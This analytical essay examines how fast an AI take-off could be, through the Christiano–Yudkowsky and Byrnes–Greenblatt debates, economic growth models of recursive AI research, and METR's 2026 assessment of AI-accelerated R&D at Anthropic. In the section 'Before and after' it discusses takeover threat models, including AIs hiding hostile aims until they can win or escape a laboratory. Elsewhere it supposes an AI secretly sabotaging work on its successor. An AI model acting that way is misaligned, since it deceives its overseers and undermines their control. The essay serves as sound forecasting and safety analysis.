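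Christiano proposed calling a take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today, so even a "slow" take-off would be very fast by historical standards. His essay, which he and Yudkowsky went through together in 2021, has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because the world starts changing sooner if weaker AI is already useful.

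Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of work by Tom Davidson, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

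Christiano's argument applies whether or not the AI has goals or rewrites itself, but it assumes that a slightly worse design is only slightly less useful. That isn't always true. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction, for example, a tiny difference in $k$ determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. If general intelligence has a similar threshold, a slightly worse version could be almost useless.

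Economic history offers few clear precedents for either side. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. One case nearly qualifies. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, although it hadn't doubled in the previous 1,200. The case doesn't strictly count because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery.

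### How often does technology jump?

Individual technologies sometimes advance abruptly. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched nearly forty technological trends for sudden advances equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. They found ten clear cases, including the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* discusses this study in connection with the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

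Ten examples show that large jumps happen, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked many of the trends because they suspected a jump. A jump on one measure also needn't give anyone much power. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was a commercial failure. Nuclear weapons did give their inventors enormous power, but building them took an industrial project with more than 100,000 workers, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

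Hanson's evidence comes from innovation in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't lumpy in any field, and that most innovation consists of "lots of little things" with an occasional bigger one. He therefore expected plenty of warning before human-level AI. Citations may be a poor measure, since a paper can be cited often without changing what anyone can build. Still, someone who expects AI to be an exception should be able to explain why.

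### A brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that people who expect a gradual take-off are themselves assuming a particular kind of AI, because they expect superintelligence to grow out of today's language models. He estimates that this group includes more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance. He expects a different kind of AI, with a learning algorithm like the human brain's, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years.

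He starts by claiming that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with this same brain design, and they can learn to operate a new kind of robot without any change to it.

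He also believes that language models will never become superintelligent, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay. He thinks they owe almost all their power to imitating human text, so they gain impressive abilities quickly, but it's unclear how they could get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language with its own grammar. A language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammar.

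Byrnes uses this difference to explain why the new design would seem useless for so long. Like AlphaZero, it would start from nothing, and most of the research would go into getting it to do anything that language models can't. Once it could reach human understanding, it could keep improving with little further work. He guesses that the remaining research would take between zero and 30 person-years. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario based on language models, which allows for millions of person-years.

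He expects the new AI to need very little hardware too, perhaps a single gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so this would be about $2 \times 10^{22}$. One commenter gave a price of roughly \$200,000 for $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and at that rate the training run would cost about \$13,000. Tens of thousands of groups could afford it, and governments that monitored large data centres would miss most of them.

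In Byrnes's scenario, people do nearly all the work of improving the AI, so strictly speaking it is a fast take-off without an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's formula, the usual route to a fast take-off is a rapid rise in $O$, the effort going into improvement. Byrnes instead expects $R$, the resistance to improvement, to be very low once someone has the right design, so a handful of human researchers could develop it into a superintelligence. He allows that the AI might then improve itself further, but it would already be superintelligent.

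Byrnes's argument also doesn't need a single agent that rewrites its own code. But it does depend heavily on a particular kind of architecture. Byrnes admits this and defends the choice with evidence about the brain.

### What could slow it down?

Christiano published his argument in February 2018, before language models could do much, so it can't have presupposed them in the way Byrnes suggests. It applies to any design that people improve step by step. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied it to the brain-like AI described there. He argued that researchers would get an inefficient version working first, and would run it on far more than one graphics card. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

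He also thought that a simple core could take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took many years of research. Byrnes's own example of games also supports this, since chess and Go programs took years to go from the level of good human players to surpassing the best.

Greenblatt put numbers on the distance. Take a skilled Go player to be two standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program to be 7.5 above it. From AlphaGo Zero's results, he estimated that covering those 5.5 standard deviations would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expected slower gains from AI in general once it matched top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the same distance would require

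$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much. Better algorithms could supply part of this, but somebody would have to find them.

Byrnes replies that a gradual take-off needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but still keeps it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think what that would be. Greenblatt's answer is efficiency, because an early version might match top experts only by using a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime.

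In his 2026 review of language models, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. In one comparison, matching GPT-2's performance became about 600 times cheaper in seven years. He suggests that this might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines. Learning algorithms and tuning together would then account for a factor of only 12.5. If researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after adopting a new approach, they might close Greenblatt's thousandfold gap quickly.

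Byrnes says this isn't very strong evidence, and he has never trained a language model. His breakdown is a rough guess made to check that his story is plausible. Even if he's right about language models, we can't infer from them how inefficient the first working version of a quite different design would be.

Another commenter questioned his evidence about the brain, arguing that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain probably contains many separate innovations. Researchers who had found half of them should then be able to build a moderately capable AI. Someone replied that this depends on the order in which the innovations are found. Engineers who copied a modern steam engine part by part might see nothing move until they added the last piece, even though earlier inventors had built simpler engines that worked. Christiano has answered the comparison with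 chimpanzees by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, whereas AI developers select for useful abilities at every stage.

To explain why nobody has found the simple core already, Byrnes points out that good ideas sometimes arrive late, as wheels on suitcases did, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He expects people to make the discovery, with language models helping about as much as a search engine does. If the models help much more than that, AI will have sped up AI research before the breakthrough, and the world will have changed more by then than he expects.

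The search may not happen in a basement, either. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes well-funded alternatives such as Yann LeCun's approach, which predicts compressed, abstract descriptions of the world instead of the next word. Projects with that much money would probably try an early version on a large cluster, as Greenblatt expects.

Large clusters could make the jump either smaller or faster. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that companies will turn to new designs only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue from there at about the same rate. It also notes that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have now done. A new design could therefore get enormous computing power almost immediately.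 That would make a sudden rise easier, but would favour a few rich companies over tens of thousands of small groups.

Byrnes thinks that if the rise were as fast as he expects, one AI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano had suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need in order to grow, such as idle chips and unsecured computers. Byrnes answers that mediocre AIs can't use opportunities that only a far better one can see. He adds that even if the rise came in three or five stages, at least one stage would still be big enough to overwhelm everything before it. That claim is plausible with five stages but much less so with fifty, so it depends on the same disagreement about bottlenecks.

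### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is mainly about AI trained by methods resembling today's, so it doesn't rely on Byrnes's premises about a brain-like design in a basement. But it does divide the future into a period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and a later period when AI could succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first attempt in the second.

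In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask why anyone should expect a sharp division between a powerless agent and one that could take over the world. They co-founded the AI company Mechanize and have an obvious interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable. They point to a wide range between the two extremes. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer anyone. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent, they would see many intermediate stages and could correct problems along the way. Barnett and his colleagues expect the same with AI, and they note that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, found faults and fixed them.

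In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection that AI might improve slowly by imagining people trying to enslave unfriendly dragons. They say it wouldn't matter much how quickly the dragons grew up, because the adults would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up more slowly would make them safer.

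The dragon example shows that the book's argument doesn't strictly need a sudden jump. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first time when it could defeat humanity, and tests on weaker systems might not show what it would do then. The argument doesn't need a single system either, since there are several dragons. But it does need the AI systems to have aims that conflict with ours and to wait until they can win.

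A slow take-off makes that last requirement harder to meet. For years, some AIs would be able to steal money or escape from a laboratory but not to take over the world. If they had hostile aims, every one of them would have to pass up these smaller opportunities or use them without being noticed. One that acted too early would give its developers the warning that Barnett and colleagues expect. In a take-off lasting weeks, there might be no time for an AI to make such a mistake, or for anyone to learn from it.

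## Do the mathematical models of take-off contain an agent?

Economists and AI researchers have written growth equations to help estimate how long a take-off would last. These equations have no term for what an AI wants, or for whether it is one system or many. They do rest on other assumptions about AI, some of them doubtful.

### From better AI to faster research

The simplest model, which Ord takes as a starting point, has a single equation:

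$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is some measure of AI capability, $k$ sets the initial pace, and the returns parameter $r$ determines how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement. If $r$ is 1, doubling $A$ doubles the speed of improvement, and $A$ grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If $r$ is below 1, doubling $A$ less than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. If $r$ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises over time.

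Suppose $A$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.7 a year. $A$ then grows as follows:

| Years | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |

The last curve has a vertical asymptote at about 2.9 years, so $A$ passes every finite number before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A model with an asymptote must stop being accurate at some point before it, though the model could fit well for much of the rise. After six months the three curves differ by only about 6 per cent, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to tell them apart.

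To say where $r$ comes from, many researchers use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace. The number $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find. If $\beta$ is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of $A$ falls as $A$ rises.

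AI changes the result because better AI supplies more labour. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of computing power $C$, and $A$ measures how efficiently its AI researchers use it. Then $L = CA$, since AI that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

which is the first equation again, with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. So $r$ is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and $\beta$ is 0.5, $r$ is 1.25 and progress accelerates. If the two numbers change places, $r$ is 0.75 and progress slows down, even though AI does all the research.

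Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition in the form $\lambda/\beta > 1$. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, in which the central values of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, which makes $r$ 1.39. Each doubling of $A$ then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

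This is weak support for such a rapid acceleration. For two of the three subfields, the plausible range of the ratio extends well below 1. An average $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because doubling the number of researchers would then multiply the pace by 2.6, whereas Jones's equation normally assumes that the pace would at most double. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues point out that some of the gains attributed to software may have needed more computing power.

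### What the equations leave out

$L$ is a quantity of labour, and the equation does not depend on who or what supplies it. One enormous machine and a million small programs produce the same curve if they do equal amounts of research, and so do a program that rewrites itself and a laboratory that trains each new model from scratch. The way the AI is organised could still affect the speed of growth, because if one large system duplicated less work than a million separate programs, $\lambda$ would be higher. That would be a reason to expect a faster explosion from a single system, but the model also allows an explosion without one.

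More detailed models don't assume an agent either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw AI research as a network of arrows. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable AI speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.8 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Existing algorithms also directly affect how easy it is to find new ones. Progress accelerates by itself if this direct effect and the strength of the loop add up to more than 1.

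A longer loop runs through the economy. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to train better AI. Customers, investors and chip factories are part of this loop, so much of it lies outside any AI system.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the current strength of the loop between algorithms and AI. They calculate that it would sustain itself if each extra point on an index of AI capability raised research effort by 15 per cent. Even a generous reading of recent gains gives only about 9 per cent, though they think the figure is rising.

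*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several organisations that learn from one another. If each improvement at a laboratory leads to further improvements there that are 0.8 times as large, progress from this source dies out when the laboratory works alone. But if each improvement also leads to gains 0.3 times as large at a rival, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, and the same is true of the rival's improvements, the total is 1.1 and the improvements grow. An industry could therefore have an intelligence explosion that none of its companies could sustain alone. Whether real companies share enough for this is a separate question, but the model doesn't need the single-system assumption, because no company has to pull ahead of the others.

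The same model separates autonomy from the strength of the feedback. One of its terms is the fraction of AI's potential contribution that passes testing and reaches the next system. This fraction could be higher in a laboratory where people quickly check and adopt good ideas than in a fully autonomous one where much of the work fails the tests.

In some of the models, the maximiser is the company developing the AI rather than the AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that the company divides its staff and computing power between tasks to get the most research done. Somebody has to direct the AI's labour towards AI research, and the company does so in these models, much as people did in Good's 1962 account by asking the machine for a better design.

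Full automation may require a weaker kind of agency. If AI does everything that human researchers do, it has to plan experiments that last for weeks and recover when they fail, and some of that work probably requires agents. But an agent that stops when its project is finished adds as much to $L$ as one with long-range aims. An AI with its own aims might even supply less labour than the equation implies, if it secretly did poor work on its successor.

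### Do more copies make better researchers?

In the formula $L = CA$, doubling the number of copies doubles the labour. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, because a thousand beginners may never think of the right experiment, however many they run.

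Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. "Capability" is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much of that work it does per unit of computing power. If staff and computing power stay fixed, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total output. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them. The laboratory can then move all its people to the other half, but if research needs every task in a fixed proportion, output at most doubles. In Tadepalli's main estimate, some tasks can make up for others, and the limit is about six times the original output. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the laboratory has no more AI labour than before.

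Tadepalli uses data on recent progress to estimate a rate of return for each condition, and both rates have to exceed 1. The rate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, but the rate for efficiency is only 1.07. At that rate, each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep up the pace. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are so poor. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year.

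Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates how quickly AI is taking over research from the growing length of the software tasks it can complete. This estimate for capability is less reliable than it looks, because a short task can still be hard for AI. Choosing which experiment to run, for example, might take an experienced researcher five minutes and still be beyond an AI that can complete a week-long coding task. If research depends on many short, difficult judgements like this, AI could run out of tasks it can take over sooner than Tadepalli estimates.

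The objection about students can also make an explosion seem more likely. Chan and colleagues note that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, improving the quality of AI adds more labour than the simple formula counts. The formula would then underestimate the effect of making AI more intelligent, as well as overestimate the effect of only making it cheaper to run.

In Tadepalli's version, an explosion could come from a collection of programs that each do a few research tasks, much like Drexler's services. This is very different from the seed AI of the early literature.

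### Is it intelligence that explodes?

When $A$ measures efficiency, the equation describes AI workers that increase in number but not in intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so if it helped more. Chan and colleagues apply the same equation to AI that becomes more capable through more efficient training. They have to assume that the number of researchers an AI is worth rises in proportion to its training efficiency, which they admit is questionable.

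Intelligence is difficult to measure directly because there is no agreed scale, and whether progress is faster than exponential can depend on the scale used. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is based on the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially on a scale of odds.

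An asymptote is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But a measure can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works on one kind of task before it makes a mistake. This becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task, even if it is still poor at everything else.

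Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ability to improve algorithms. An AI could keep getting better at this while its ability to run a business or negotiate a treaty hardly changed, perhaps because there was too little data to learn from. They accept that narrow progress could spill over into broader abilities. For example, such an AI might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

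People who argue that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous usually infer that it would produce a machine that can outwit everyone at everything. A value of $r$ above 1 justifies that inference only if growth in one skill also improves the others.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Jones's equation, as Ord and others apply it to AI, assumes that more labour is enough to speed up research. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but only enough chips to run a hundred experiments at a time, most of the researchers will have to wait.

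Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They looked at how the companies responded when wages rose relative to the price of computing:

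$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right)$$

$K$ is the computing power a company uses for research, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage, $p$ is the price of computing power and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If $\sigma$ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to computing prices leads the company to use about 2 per cent more computing power per member of staff.

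If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that an explosion requires only that $\lambda$ exceed $\beta$, as before. If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra AI labour eventually stops helping. An explosion would then require $\beta$ to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves.

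Their first estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which favours an explosion. They then considered the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power, so a laboratory with many more chips may still be unable to run more experiments. Better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion, and developers use the savings to train even larger models. On this assumption, the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

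Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024. It showed research using a third as much as training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although the calculation was meant to show how that number affects research. They acknowledge that this could make the second result badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing in a different way.

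Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that the ideal test would be for laboratories to give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare the results. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the computing power.

The design of the AI matters here because it affects how much computing power researchers need for experiments. That need doesn't depend on whether the AI has goals, which is what critics usually have in mind. Researchers can already predict some properties of large language models from much smaller ones, and the better these predictions become, the less computing power they need to test each idea. A brain-like AI that could train on a single graphics card, as Byrnes imagines, would hardly be limited by the computing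 power available for experiments.

### How short can the loop get?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers have to train, test and install a new model before it can help. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time", and shows that it has a large effect on how an explosion unfolds.

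In the example with $r = 1.5$, suppose that improvements arrive only once every six months:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + 0.35\,A_n^{1.5}$$

After two and a half years, $A$ is about 8 instead of 64. It is about 15 after three years, when the continuous curve has already passed its asymptote, and about 4,900 after five. Growth is still faster than exponential, but it never reaches an asymptote, because any period contains a finite number of six-month rounds and each round adds a finite amount. This would be true however large the improvements were, as long as the rounds didn't keep getting shorter.

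Ord proves that growth reaches an asymptote if and only if it meets two conditions. Where $T_n$ is the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the improvement in that round, they are

$$\sum_n T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_n \Delta A_n = \infty$$

In other words, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and the improvements have to add up without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers develop the next ones. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

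There is an asymptote only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. The size of the improvements matters little by comparison. Adding 1 to $A$ in every round would be enough if the rounds shortened as they do in Solomonoff's example.

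Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A new generation of chipmaking machinery can take decades, and Chan and colleagues say that a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Ord expects growth to accelerate while machines remove human delays, then settle at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

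The self-modification assumption is more justified here than anywhere else in these models. A program that edits its own working code could start the next round within seconds, while a laboratory that trains a new network must wait months. So someone who expects a take-off to last hours, as Yudkowsky once did, has reason to imagine a system that rewrites itself. But the changes a system can make that quickly are usually small. Ord considers an AI that keeps redesigning its harness, the software around the model, and thinks it would soon run out of improvements unless the model changed too. Today's fastest loops are too limited to sustain an explosion by themselves.

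### A predictor that improves alone

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, does put an agent into the mathematics and argues that it would not explode. The target is Bostrom's formula, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort put into improvement divided by recalcitrance, the resistance to it. Suppose an agent's effort and the resistance it meets both increase steadily with its intelligence $I$:

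$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{aI + b}{cI + d}$$

As $I$ grows, the right-hand side approaches $a/c$. If $a$ is 2 and $c$ is 1, the agent eventually gains about two units a year, however intelligent it becomes, so its growth is linear.

To find out whether resistance would really increase, Benthall looks at prediction, which almost every other skill relies on. In the standard account, an agent learns from data by Bayes' rule:

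$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

$H$ is a hypothesis, such as that a patient has influenza, and $D$ is the data, such as a high temperature. $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability the agent gave the hypothesis before it saw the data.

Benthall identifies four ways for the agent to predict better. It can calculate more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can change its prior, but without new evidence it has no good reason to prefer a different one, so any improvement would be luck. And it can get better data, but only by interacting with the world. An agent that only rewrites its own program would therefore eventually run out of ways to improve.

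This seems right, but it doesn't show how far away the limits are. A program that wastes nearly all its computing power could become thousands of times faster before reaching the limits of its hardware. Computation alone can also produce some useful data, as when AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself.

The argument is most convincing against a single program improving itself in isolation, and the growth equations don't describe such a program. A laboratory can buy more chips, run experiments and collect new data. Benthall recognises that hardware and data depend on an agent's surroundings, and calls the argument "not decisive" for that reason. If growth depends on hardware and data, Benthall expects many systems to compete for resources rather than one agent to be in control, and thinks rules about hardware and data may matter more than the people who design algorithms. Chips and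 data could also become harder to obtain as AI improves, which would slow a laboratory as well as a lone agent, much as $\beta$ does in Jones's equation.

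## What kind of AI is speeding up AI research now?

AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, in a way that looks much more like the laboratory in the growth models than like a lone program rewriting itself. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, which the team didn't get to try.

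### How much faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the pace of improvement at about twice what it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what counts as success and grade the result. Not everyone on the team agreed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

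Most of the public evidence comes from one index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Assuming other distributions of task difficulty gives estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these distributions fit the data about equally well.

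The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

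METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't check the most important parts of the argument because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. It may be, though METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

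Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. A private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, which covers expected as well as observed acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

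### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress overall, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms, and researchers work on the algorithms. Suppose computing power contributes $c$ to the growth rate and algorithms contribute $s$. If the total doubles while $c$ stays the same, the new contribution from algorithms, $s'$, has to satisfy

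$$\frac{s'}{s} = \frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If algorithms and computing power contributed equally at the start, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast. If computing power contributed half as much as algorithms, the figure is two and a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour when the number of chips is fixed. Finding improvements two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough estimate rises to about ten times as much labour.

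Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and someone may do their own work 12 times faster and still spend most of the week waiting for a training run. Cotra's figure of ten depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure but got no reliable answer. If labour is a poorer substitute than Cotra assumes, researchers would have needed an even bigger boost to double the pace, or something else must have helped.

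Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The scores of unreleased models suggest that the trend itself has changed and that the rise wasn't a single leap, but the new trend could be steady progress at twice the old rate rather than a rate that keeps doubling. As in the growth models, a year of rough measurements can't distinguish the two very well.

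### Who does what in the loop

Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into the company's codebase, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. This is Kwa's own view, and others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If Claude uses thirty lines where a person would have used ten, much of the increase disappears.

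One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. So the loop seems to run roughly like this. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, and Claude writes the code and helps run the test. If the results are good, the company can use the change to train a new model, which the staff then use to test further ideas.

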